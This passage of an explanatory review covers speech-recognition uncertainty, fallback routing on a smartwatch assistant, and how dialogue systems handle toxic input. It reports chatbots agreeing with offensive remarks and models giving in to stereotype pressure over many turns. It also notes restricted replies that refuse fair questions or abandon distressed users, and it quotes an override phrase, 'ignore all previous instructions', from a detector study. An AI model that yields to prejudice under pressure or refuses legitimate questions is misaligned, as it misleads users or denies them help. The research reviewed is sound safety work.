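The score also doesn't show why a word is doubtful. If a passing lorry drowned out a name, the user can say it again. If the audio was clear but the name is unfamiliar to the recogniser, repeating it will probably produce the same mistake, so the user should spell it. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tries to distinguish these cases.

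Peng and colleagues left the recogniser unchanged and trained four small neural networks on its internal signals. One flags words that poor sound has probably corrupted, and another flags words that the recogniser has probably misunderstood in clear audio. A third checks each 80-millisecond slice of the recording for speech that produced no text. To train it, they distorted clean recordings and marked the words that were missing from the transcript. The fourth labels the type of disturbance, such as noise, echo or a gap in the signal. A language model, GPT-5.2, receives the transcript with these flags and can ask the user up to three rounds of questions.

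On clear recordings of financial calls, the detector flagged 58% of the wrong words and a confidence threshold flagged 24%, while each also flagged about 4% of the correct words. For accented speech, the detector flagged 39% of the wrong words and the threshold 13%. The detector's lead was smaller in distorted audio, at 52% to 42%, and the threshold did better on one small set of unfamiliar recordings. The detector found 63% of dropped words when part of the recording was missing, but only 22% in steady background noise.

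Peng and colleagues also compared asking the user with correcting the text silently. For the silent correction, GPT-5.2 received the recogniser's four most likely transcriptions and either chose one or rewrote the text. The table gives the word error rate after each method.

| Recordings | No correction | Silent correction | Up to three rounds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| News read aloud in quiet conditions | 4.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
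| English with an Indian accent | 6.1% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Financial calls with added noise | 17.6% | 17.1% | 12.1% |

On clear news readings, a user would have gained nothing by answering questions. In noise, the correct words were missing from all four transcriptions, so the language model had nothing to recover them from, and asking the user reduced the error rate by 31%. These results suggest correcting silently when the right words are probably among the candidates and asking when they probably aren't.

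The clarifying questions also improved the assistant's answers. GPT-5.2, again used as a judge, gave answers to distorted spoken instructions an average of 69 out of 100 without clarification and 83 with it. Answers based on the correct text of the instructions scored 84.

However, all of these users were simulated by GPT-5.2, which knew the intended sentence or at least its meaning, and a synthetic voice spoke most of the replies. When Peng and colleagues gave that voice the original speaker's Indian accent, the error rate after clarification was 5.2% instead of 4.7%, so about a third of the gain disappeared. Uncooperative simulated users did not lower the answer scores, but the system received their replies as text, so it could not mishear them.

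The study also did not measure how much the questions would annoy people. If 4% of correct words were wrongly flagged, and the mistakes were independent, 56% of perfectly transcribed 20-word sentences would contain at least one wrongly flagged word. The figure would be lower if the mistakes clustered. In one sample exchange, three questions reduced the error rate in a remark about bank loans from 41% to 2.4%, but the last question was partly about whether the speaker had said "you know". A system that applied the cost rule would ignore a doubtful word unless the word could change what the system does next.

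Noticing an error mattered more than identifying its cause. In noisy recordings where the system misidentified the cause, clarification still produced about 60% of the usual improvement. When the detectors missed an error, the recording passed through essentially unchanged, and this happened to more than 300 recordings in each run of the noise test.

### What triggers a fallback on a smartwatch

*Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* examines doubtful input in daily use through six months of recordings from a German-language smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people, most of them between 60 and 90. The watch can call for help, record blood pressure, give reminders and answer general questions. It turns on its microphone when the wearer touches the screen or when it has asked a question, such as whether the wearer has had enough to drink.

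The assistant fell back whenever its confidence in the user's intent was below a threshold, which happened on 6–7% of requests. The researchers started with 7,857 such inputs from more than 500 people. They removed answers given in the middle of a dialogue, exact duplicates and empty transcripts, leaving 3,030 distinct utterances. They sorted these by whether the speaker was addressing the watch, whether the request was clear, and whether the watch could carry it out.

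| Type of utterance | Number | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech not meant for the watch | 2,138 | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| Clear request that the watch supports | 731 | 24.1% | Carry it out |
| Clear request that it doesn't support | 103 | 3.4% | Explain what it can do |
| Vague or incomplete request | 52 | 1.7% | Ask what the user means |
| Several competing requests | 6 | 0.2% | Ask which one to carry out |

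The unintended speech included conversations with other people and a fragment of a medicine advert telling listeners to consult their doctor or pharmacy. The recogniser had also garbled many of the supported requests. One user who wanted maximum volume appeared to have asked for "decimal" volume, and another user's two cups of coffee became two buttons, because the German words *Tassen* (cups) and *Tasten* (buttons) sound alike.

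A standard "I can't help with that" message would have suited only 103 of these 3,030 utterances, and it would have been false for the 731 supported requests. "Could you rephrase that?" would have given the users who made those requests another chance, but it would also have interrupted more than 2,000 conversations and broadcasts unrelated to the watch.

These are shares of distinct utterances, so they don't show how often each problem occurred. When the researchers ran a classifier over all 7,857 original inputs, the proportion of unintended speech was higher still. The labels are also partly guesswork, because the annotators read isolated transcripts and could not ask the speakers what they meant. The data contain only inputs that scored below the threshold, so they leave out any that the assistant confidently misunderstood.

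### The fallback router can make errors too

The researchers tested a two-stage classifier for choosing the right response. A filter first separates speech meant for the watch from everything else, which the system ignores. A router then assigns each remaining utterance to one of 18 skills, such as weather or emergency calls, or labels it as unsupported or unclear.

The study compared small classifiers with three language models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen 3.5 4B and GPT-4.1 nano. The small classifiers use an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and a simple statistical method that learns which numbers go with which label. The counts below follow from the filter's reported precision and recall.

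| Filter | Genuine requests ignored (of 892) | Stray speech let through (of 2,138) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 embeddings, logistic regression | about 89 | about 188 | 90.8% |
| E5 embeddings, support vector machine | about 166 | about 95 | 91.3% |
| Gemma 4, with examples in the prompt | about 153 | about 176 | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, without examples | about 225 | about 149 | 87.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, with examples in the prompt | about 6 | about 1,667 | 44.8% |

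The support vector machine has the highest accuracy. It lets through 93 fewer stray utterances than logistic regression but ignores 77 more genuine requests. Logistic regression is therefore the better choice if ignoring a request is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as responding to stray speech, which is surely the case on a watch that places emergency calls.

Qwen classified almost every input as a request, but its scores were more informative than its decisions. Given a random genuine request and a random stray utterance, it scored the request higher about 93% of the time. Most of its errors therefore came from its decision threshold, and setting that threshold on labelled examples would probably have fixed many of them.

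The router showed a similar gap. The best small classifier chose the right label for 84% of utterances, and the best language model for 76%. The small classifiers took about 40 milliseconds per utterance, nearly all of it for the embedding, while the language models took roughly 200 to 1,700 milliseconds across the two stages. But the small classifiers had been trained on thousands of labelled utterances from this watch, while the language models had only a prompt. The language models were also small ones, chosen for speed and cost, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

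If the best filter keeps 90% of genuine requests and the router labels 84% of those correctly, about 76% receive the right response, assuming the two stages' errors are independent. The study measured the labels and did not test whether users got what they wanted.

The kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. The researchers regard a wrong skill or a response to stray speech as high risk, and a needless clarification as low risk because it adds only one turn. They acknowledge that their scores still count all errors equally, even a missed emergency. Their prompt also told the language models to label an utterance as unintended when unsure, which means the system stays silent. Under the rule for staying silent, the system should ask whenever p exceeds A/S. If ignoring a real call for help is 1,000 times as bad as asking a needless question, the watch should ask about anything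 with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real call.

In another test, the researchers put an older intent classifier in front of the router. The classifier picked the five most likely skills, and the language model could choose only from these or the two fallback labels. Accuracy fell for all three models, from 75% to 68% for Gemma, from 76% to 72% for Qwen and from 76% to 73% for GPT-4.1 nano. However, Qwen's precision rose from 0.70 to 0.77 and its F1 score from 0.68 to 0.71, both averaged equally over all labels.

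The loss of accuracy probably came from a cascading error inside the mechanism meant to catch such errors. If the older classifier leaves the correct skill off its list, the language model cannot choose it and must pick a wrong skill or declare the request unsupported or unclear. The researchers did not measure how often this happened, so the shorter list may have lowered accuracy in some other way. An oracle test that added the correct skill to every list would show how much of the loss was due to the older classifier.

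## Why toxic and biased input needs a different reply

A confidence threshold won't stop an insult that the recogniser has transcribed perfectly. The system has understood the message, so under the rules for uncertain input it should go ahead and answer. The case for giving a restricted reply instead, such as a short refusal or a change of subject, rests on three premises:

1. Toxic input makes a harmful reply more likely.
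2. A harmful reply costs more than a dull one.
3. The system often can't tell which of its draft replies are harmful.

Let h be the chance that the ordinary reply to a message would be harmful, H the cost of a harmful reply and D the cost of a dull one. Suppose that a check on draft replies catches a share r of the harmful ones. Ignoring the small cost of replacing those drafts, the restricted reply is better when

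h × (1 − r) × H > D

Suppose a harmful reply is 50 times as bad as a dull one, and nothing checks the system's drafts. If a friendly message has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful reply, answering it normally is on average as bad as 0.05 dull replies, so the system should do so. If an insult raises the chance to 5%, answering normally is as bad as 2.5 dull replies, and the system should give a dull reply instead. But if a check caught 80% of harmful drafts, that figure would fall to 0.5, and the normal reply would be better again. The argument for a different reply therefore depends on harmful replies being much worse than dull ones, toxic input making them more likely, and no check catching most of them.

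### Three kinds of harm

*SAFETYKIT* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) divides harmful behaviour by chatbots into three types. Two of these are the "instigator effect", in which the system produces harmful content itself, and the "yea-sayer effect", in which it agrees with a harmful statement or otherwise responds badly to it. For example, when a tester wrote that women exaggerate their problems at work, Microsoft's chatbot Zo replied, "Heck women :(".

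The "impostor effect" occurs when a system gives a false impression of what it is or can do. A person taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asked Apple's assistant Siri how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that drinking was safe until then. That exchange wasn't toxic, but a biased question can have a similar result. If a system confidently explains why an ethnic group drives badly, it makes an invented fact sound like expert knowledge.

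### Copying the user's tone

A language model writes text that fits the text before it, and in its training data one insult often follows another. Toxic input can therefore make the reply toxic too. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) tested this on seven models. They took prompts from the DecodingTrust collection, which has one set that tends to elicit toxic output and one that doesn't. They then scored the models' output with Google's Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer.

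| Model | Toxicity rate, toxic prompts | Toxicity rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.4% | 20.9% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.6% | 10.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.0% | 5.9% |

These rates are probably the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic output, which is the usual meaning of the measure. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but they can't be, because many exceed the maximum scores reported beside them.

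The Instruct versions are the same models fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions. Fine-tuning lowered the rate on toxic prompts by 20 points for Mistral and 36 for Llama, and lowered the rate on harmless prompts by an even larger proportion. As a result, toxic prompts raised the rate about fivefold in the original models, but 17-fold and 24-fold in the fine-tuned ones. Toxic input is therefore still a strong warning sign in a model that developers have made safer.

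However, many of the prompts are unfinished sentences, and finishing an obscene sentence is a different task from answering an insult. One output completed the insult and then declined to engage with such language. The models are also small and much weaker than the leading assistants of 2026.

Dinan and colleagues tested five older chatbots. At least one of three detectors flagged between 1% and 13% of each chatbot's replies to friendly input, and between 19% and 44% of its replies to unsafe input. One of the chatbots, Kuki, works largely from handwritten rules. Its replies that all three detectors flagged had often repeated some or all of the user's message, so copying isn't confined to language models.

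Deployed assistants now do much better. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied public conversations with the assistant Grok on the social network X between March and October 2025. A classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%, mostly for obscenity or insults and none for threats or attacks on a group. Three annotators read them all and found two main causes. Some users had asked Grok to play a foul-mouthed character, and others had been hostile or profane themselves. When one user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water and then swore at Grok, it explained the effect of heat on muscle proteins in equally profane language.

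The 0.09% covers replies to all users, so it doesn't show how often Grok copied hostile users. X may also have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some other current assistants ended the conversation, while others paused or carried on with the task. The risk of copying abuse is a good reason to restrict a small model that a company runs itself, but a weak reason to restrict a leading assistant.

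### Agreeing with an offensive statement

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied how often replies endorse offensive remarks. The researchers collected 2,000 Reddit threads and had two language models, DialoGPT and GPT-3, add replies. Paid workers then labelled which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed with earlier comments.

People agreed with the comment in 42% of their replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of their replies to safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to answer an offensive comment unless they share its view. A model trained on such threads learns the same pattern, and both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

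Training a model to be pleasant did not solve the problem. Facebook had fine-tuned its chatbot Blender on polite, empathetic conversations. In a human evaluation on 250 offensive threads, Blender gave the fewest offensive replies of four models (14%) but agreed with the offensive comment most often (26%). Many of its replies began with phrases like "I know right?" Baheti and colleagues also retrained DialoGPT on inoffensive, neutral replies, which lowered its offensive replies from 26% to 18% and its agreement from 21% to 17%.

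### Accepting the prejudice in a question

Biased questions can lead a model to agree in a less obvious way. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models 100 requests for advice, each built on a stereotype. Another language model played the user, who believed the stereotype and offered a new argument after each reply, for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model eventually stated the stereotype as a general truth.

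| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 10 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 54% | 62% |

All four models took the correct position on the first turn every time, so a test with single questions would not have revealed a problem. When they gave in under pressure, it was rarely because they had lost track of the right answer. For the three models that produce readable reasoning, the correct position still appeared in 65% to 87% of the reasoning that Tang and colleagues examined from cases where the model gave in. Across these questions and a second set based on factual errors, emotional appeals were the most effective tactic, weakening the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 26% across all tactics.

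Few real users would argue for 25 turns, so the last column probably overstates the everyday risk. But the strict definition also leaves out some harmful replies. One traveller asked a question that assumed Vietnamese people are thieves, and the model replied that the traveller need not believe this of everyone but should act as if it were true. Under the definition, this reply didn't count as stating the stereotype, even though it advised the traveller to discriminate.

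The wording of a question also affects how accurately a model answers. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on factual claims, using questions that took the claim for granted to five different degrees. At its medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, fell from 79% accuracy at the weakest degree to 30% at the strongest.

A system can check what each question assumes before answering, but most questions assume nothing false, and checkers reject too many true assumptions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and judged that about 13% contained a false assumption. They also tested fact-checking on simple questions about the world, where Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 94% of the false assumptions but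 accepted only 76% of the true ones.

If those rates held for 1,000 ordinary questions with one assumption each, the system would correctly challenge about 122 users and wrongly challenge about 206. It would do worse on questions about cancer, where it accepted only 31% of the true assumptions. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by the 13% estimate, simply answering the question scored better than every method designed to catch false assumptions. The first turns in the stereotype test suggest that prejudices about groups may be easier to recognise than obscure factual errors, so a check limited to such prejudices would probably raise fewer false alarms than one applied to every assumption.

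### Keeping what the user said

Toxic input can also do harm after the conversation has moved on. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it offensive material, and it began posting abuse, including the remark that feminists "should all burn in hell". Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Some posts repeated users' words on request, so it isn't clear how much Tay had learned.

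Assistants today can keep toxic input even though they don't usually retrain themselves as they talk. The message stays in the context, many assistants save facts about a user for later conversations, and developers may train new models on old chats. If a system like Emora recorded a racist joke as one of the user's interests, it could bring the subject up again several turns later.

Replacing the reply does not remove these stored copies. Zeng and colleagues also found that insults and threats accumulate over a session, so the context may grow more toxic with each turn. A system that blocks a message should therefore also keep it out of the user's saved profile and the reply generator's training data, though developers may need labelled examples of abuse to train a safety classifier.

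### Whether the system can recognise a harmful draft

If the system could recognise every harmful reply it drafted, it could answer toxic messages normally and replace only those replies. In 2021, systems were far from able to do this. Only 3% of DialoGPT's offensive replies in Baheti and colleagues' data contained profanity, so a profanity filter would have missed nearly all of them. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.71 for offensive comments in general but only 0.49 for those DialoGPT wrote.

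Agreement was harder still to detect. Dinan and colleagues gave chatbots hateful statements in three forms, such as "X are Y" and "I think X are Y". This small change in wording could shift Blender's reply from strong agreement to mild disagreement. DialoGPT often began with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the statement. A detector that looked for negations counted this as disagreement because it contained the word "don't".

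Current language models are better at recognising harmful replies. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies in the stereotype test, reading each one along with the user's message, and a human annotator agreed with 90% of its verdicts in a sample of 50. So the claim that a system can't recognise its own harmful replies is weaker than it was, at least where there is time for a second model to read each draft. A voice agent that must reply within a second often doesn't have that time.

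### When the restricted reply does the harm

The premise that a harmful reply is worse than a dull one assumes that a dull reply is nearly harmless. That is true when someone is goading a chatbot for fun, but not when a user in distress writes "I can't fucking take this any more" and the system suggests talking about films, leaving them without support.

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu et al., 2022) deals with this by labelling messages according to what the system should do next. "Casual" messages need no special care, and "Needs Caution" covers rude, biased or unethical ones. "Needs Intervention" is for medical problems and imminent danger, where the right response is to seek help from a person. With a single label for unsafe input, the system would give the same refusal to messages in the last two groups.

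With restricted replies, a system can also refuse a fair question. "Where does the stereotype about Asian drivers come from?" contains nearly the same words as the biased question about drivers, but a user can ask it without accepting the stereotype. Kim and colleagues warn that stock replies can block conversations about race and gender and so exclude the people most affected by prejudice.

Finally, an evasive reply leaves a false claim unchallenged. When Dinan and colleagues labelled chatbots' replies to hateful statements, they agreed that "I'm not sure what you mean by that" did not affirm the statement, but thought that confusion might be a poor response to an obviously offensive message. Kim and colleagues argue that a user may even take a neutral reply as approval. The most common kind of fallback, such as "I'm not sure about that", suits a question the system can't answer, but it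 makes a racist claim sound debatable.

In the formula, D is small for an idle provocation and large for a cry for help or a sincere question. A single threshold for all toxic input will therefore wrongly restrict some replies.

### Answering constructively

The main alternative is to answer the problem directly. Deng, Lei and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* that the usual failure with problematic messages is to agree passively. They describe prosocial dialogue as trying to lead the user, constructively and respectfully, towards behaviour that follows social norms and benefits others.

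Kim and colleagues built a collection of 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic. In one, the speaker admits to seeing someone overdose and telling nobody. Three language models of the time had generated replies that condoned this remark. GPT-3 generated the problematic speaker's lines, and paid workers wrote the responses, basing each on a short rule such as "You should look out for others." The responses tend to ask a question before criticising, show empathy and suggest a better course of action.

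They then trained two models on the collection. Canary labels a message and writes the relevant rule, and Prost writes a rule followed by a reply. In 400 comparisons on similar conversations, judges preferred Prost's reply 59% of the time and Instruct GPT-3's 20% of the time, though Prost had an advantage because it was trained on this kind of conversation. In a test on real offensive comments from Reddit, Prost's replies disagreed with 39% of the comments and Instruct GPT-3's with 3%.

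A classifier also flagged 19% of Prost's replies to those comments as offensive, compared with 3% for Instruct GPT-3. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because detectors misclassify sentences that reject a prejudice, since such sentences have to mention it. An output check with this flaw would block some of the best replies and replace them with dull ones.

Constructive replies also carry risks. Canary gave the right label only 77% of the time, and it sometimes treated casual remarks as needing caution or even intervention, so a user who had said nothing wrong could receive a lecture. The rules also reflect the views of the people who wrote them, most of whom were white, liberal-leaning Americans, and some users would reasonably dispute them.

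It is harder to tell whether a constructive reply changes anyone's mind. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with people who had posted toxic comments. About 21% of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The chatbots typically stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This sometimes got the conversation back on track, but in many other cases the person gave up.

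The approach seemed to affect how people responded. In the first wave of the study, 12% of the conversations in which the person responded showed some reflection and 29% contained hostility. In a second wave, which tried different approaches, including a more conversational one, 34% showed reflection and 11% contained hostility. Different people may have taken part in each wave, which could explain some of the change. Reflection during a chat is also weaker evidence than a change in what someone later posts.

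## Detecting toxic input, and the mistakes detectors make

A system can give the designer's preferred fallback reply only if a detector flags the right messages. Detectors come in three main types. A word list flags any message that contains certain words or patterns. A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score toxicity, and it flags messages that score above a threshold. A language model can also act as a judge, comparing each message with a written definition of what to flag. Some language models, known as guard models, are trained further for this job.

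For years the standard classifier was Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Zhang and colleagues also used it to score the models' output in their toxicity test. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another one. Teams that still use Perspective have to choose a replacement, which may make quite different mistakes.

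### Word lists, classifiers and language models

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared all three types on HateCheck, a public collection of short test messages. They used 973 harmless English messages that resemble hate speech, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", and about 140 examples of implicit hate, which has no slurs, profanity or open insults.

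The last column of the table shows how well each detector separates the two groups. It is the chance that a random hateful message gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. (The word list gives no scores, so its figure is the average of its accuracy on each group.)

| Detector | Harmless messages flagged | Implicit hate missed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
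| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Trained classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Small guard model (Qwen3Guard 0.6B) | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Larger guard model (Qwen3Guard 8B) | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, a 7B guard model | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

The word list did worse than guessing. When Sabadin and colleagues lengthened it by putting very common words back in, misses fell to 45.7% but false alarms rose to 70.2%. PolyGuard missed almost no toxic messages but flagged more harmless ones than the word list did. It separates toxic from harmless messages slightly better than the larger Qwen3Guard does, so a higher threshold would probably give it a balance of errors similar to Qwen3Guard's.

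These messages are deliberately difficult, and false-alarm rates would be much lower in ordinary conversation. The guard models' makers also designed them to judge requests to an assistant, not hate speech. Even so, individual human annotators scored 0.99 on the same messages. Results were far worse in some other languages. The larger Qwen3Guard missed 63% of implicit hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, so a good score in English is weak evidence of how well a detector will work for users who write in other languages.

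General-purpose language models can also mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tested seven of them on news comments that human raters had labelled. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it at least four times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

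All seven models had this bias to some degree. Yue and Vance did not find it when they tested Haiku on dialogues between people and chatbots, where it would be a serious problem because users address the chatbot as "you" all the time. The result is still a good reason to test a judge on the kind of text it will read.

### Why the earlier turns matter

Many detectors read one message at a time, although its meaning can depend on what came before. "What about Mexicans?" is harmless after a question about national dishes, but after a request for insulting jokes it is a request for more. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) grouped players' messages into 50-line conversations for this reason. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling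 planning a surprise present.

Context can also make a message seem less toxic. In the news comments, raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of replies toxic, while other raters who also saw the comments being answered called 1.2% toxic. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the two groups of raters.

However, giving the same context to a language model didn't make it judge more like a person. With each further level of replies, Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more than the human rate when Haiku didn't see the earlier comment, and by 1.59 points more when it did. A team that adds earlier turns to its detector's input should measure both kinds of error again, because the extra text may cause new false alarms.

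### Two detectors on the same conversations

Zeng and colleagues, whose word patterns for profanity appeared earlier, conducted the most detailed study of abuse aimed at language models. It covers 777,453 English conversations, with about 1.5 million user turns, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out and compare models. The conversations date from April to August 2023.

Zeng and colleagues ran two detectors over every user turn. One was a set of word patterns in eight categories, including insults, threats and attempts to make the model drop its rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The other was OpenAI's moderation classifier, of which they used the harassment and hate labels. The patterns flagged 31,755 turns and the classifier flagged 16,484, but the two overlapped on only 3,240.

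The two detectors gave the same verdict on 97.2% of turns, which sounds impressive until one notices that neither flags most turns. Two detectors that flagged turns at random at the same rates would agree on 96.8%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (0.9721 − 0.9683) ÷ (1 − 0.9683) = 0.12

Agreement was this low because the detectors measure different things. The classifier detects toxic content, whoever it is aimed at, so it flags a request for a racist joke. The patterns match hostility and pressure directed at the assistant, which may contain no toxic words. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 223 of the turns that only the classifier had flagged for harassment, and found that 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the assistant.

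Zeng and colleagues estimated how often users really mistreat the assistant by multiplying the number of flags in each group by the share that such checks found genuine.

| Flagged by | User turns | Share genuine | Estimated genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,260 |
| Classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,130 |
| Total | 44,999 | | about 13,470 |

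This lowers the rate from 3.00% of user turns to 0.90%. "Mistreatment" also covers more than abuse. About half of the patterns' correct matches were attempts to override the model's rules or press it for sexual content, so insults and threats are even rarer.

The correction removes false alarms but does not add the cases that both detectors missed. In the small check mentioned earlier, 4 of 29 unflagged turns contained mistreatment. If that share held for all unflagged turns, the true rate would be about 14%. It is probably much lower, because the 29 turns came from one small part of the data and all four cases involved role-play or pressure for content. Still, 0.90% is best read as the rate of mistreatment that these two detectors can find.

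The rate for another service could easily differ. Arena users often set out to test a model's limits, and 37% of the flagged turns were exact copies of earlier ones. The share of conversations with flagged harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this spread was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so it mainly reflects which users each model attracted. *ShareChat* (2025) reports that OpenAI's classifier, across all its categories of toxic content, flagged 2.9% of user turns in one collection of chatbot conversations and 6.05% in another. A team needs to measure its own traffic, ideally by having people read a random sample that includes unflagged messages.

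### When hostility comes, and what an apology has to do with it

Attempts to coerce the model are most common in the first turn. The patterns that detect them flagged 1.14% of first turns and 0.53% of second turns, which suggests that many users arrive with a prepared text. Profanity, insults and threats become more common as a conversation goes on. In conversations of at least twelve user turns, the share of turns flagged for these rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth.

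Zeng and colleagues attribute the rise to growing frustration, which is plausible. But nearly nine in ten flags in this group were for profanity, and most of the flagged profanity they checked was not hostile to the assistant. Some of the rise could come from fiction containing profanity, if that is more common in long conversations.

Hostility was also more common after an apology. When the assistant had just apologised, 3.16% of users' next turns matched one of the patterns, compared with 1.66% after other replies. A little of this difference comes from the method, because the patterns include "stop apologising", which few people would write to an assistant that hadn't apologised. But the difference remains after excluding the noisiest categories, including that one (1.40% against 0.56%), and it also appears in the moderation classifier's labels (1.73% against 0.64%).

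Hostility after an apology may have other causes. Assistants apologise when they have made a mistake or are refusing a request, and either can make a user angry. Users who are already hostile may also receive more apologies. With controls for refusals, reply length and similar factors, the odds of a hostile next turn were 1.56 times as high after an apology. This fell to 1.25 with a further control for whether the user's previous turn was hostile.

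Across models, the link reverses: models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies. These were probably the better-trained models, which may have frustrated people less or attracted calmer users. Only an experiment that adds or removes apologies at random could separate these explanations. The experiment should also vary whether the user gets help, because more than half of the genuine apologies that Zeng and colleagues checked came with a refusal or no real answer.

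### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if toxic messages are rare enough. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe messages that the detector flags. Precision then depends on how common unsafe messages are:

precision = (prevalence × recall) ÷ (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 0.9% of messages are unsafe and the detector has a recall of 90%. Among 100,000 messages, 900 are unsafe, and the detector catches 810 of them. The false alarms come from the other 99,100 messages, which are safe.

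| False-alarm rate | Safe messages flagged | Unsafe messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,955 | 810 | 14% |
| 0.5% | about 496 | 810 | 62% |

With a 5% false-alarm rate, six out of seven rebukes would go to users who had done nothing wrong. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 14% to 15%, so at this prevalence the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall.

Published test results can hide the problem, because on a test set in which half the messages are unsafe, the same detector has a precision of 95%. False alarms also add up over a conversation. If they occur independently in 5% of safe messages, about 40% of harmless ten-message conversations will contain at least one. At a rate of 0.5%, about 5% will.

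### False alarms on group names and dialects

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whose messages are wrongly flagged. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Perspective, with about five million queries. The services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate. They flagged too many replies that argued against hate speech and too many slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed. All five also missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

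A likely cause is that abusive training examples mention these groups so often that a classifier learns to associate their names with abuse. Word lists can have the same fault. The list that Sabadin and colleagues tested caught implicit hate largely because it contained words like "gay" and "black", but these words also caused many of its false alarms. Someone who writes "I'm gay and my parents have stopped speaking to me" could therefore get a refusal when they need support.

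Detectors make similar errors with dialects. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave text in African American English toxicity scores that were 1.8 times higher on average than those for text in standard American English, and "identity hate" scores that were 8.8 times higher. Average scores don't show how many harmless messages cross the threshold, and the ratio would matter little if all the scores were tiny. But when one dialect scores higher throughout, a single threshold will flag more of its speakers.

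Some of the bias comes from the human labels. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its author's probable dialect. Collecting more labels without giving annotators this information would therefore reproduce the bias.

The obvious check is to measure false alarms separately for each group, but small samples can mislead. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a detector has the same 10% error rate for ten groups, and the test has 100 messages per group, the measured rates for the best and worst groups will still differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. A test needs about 200 messages per group to reliably detect that one group's error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 per group to detect a 5-point difference.

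In a voice system, the speech recogniser can add to the bias. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) cites large gaps in word error rate between Black and white American speakers across five major recognisers. A speaker of African American English may then get both a less accurate transcript and a detector that is more likely to flag the dialect as toxic.

### When the transcript is wrong

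A detector that reads a transcript inherits the recogniser's errors. A recogniser can transcribe an ordinary word as an obscene one, add words that nobody said, or omit spoken words.

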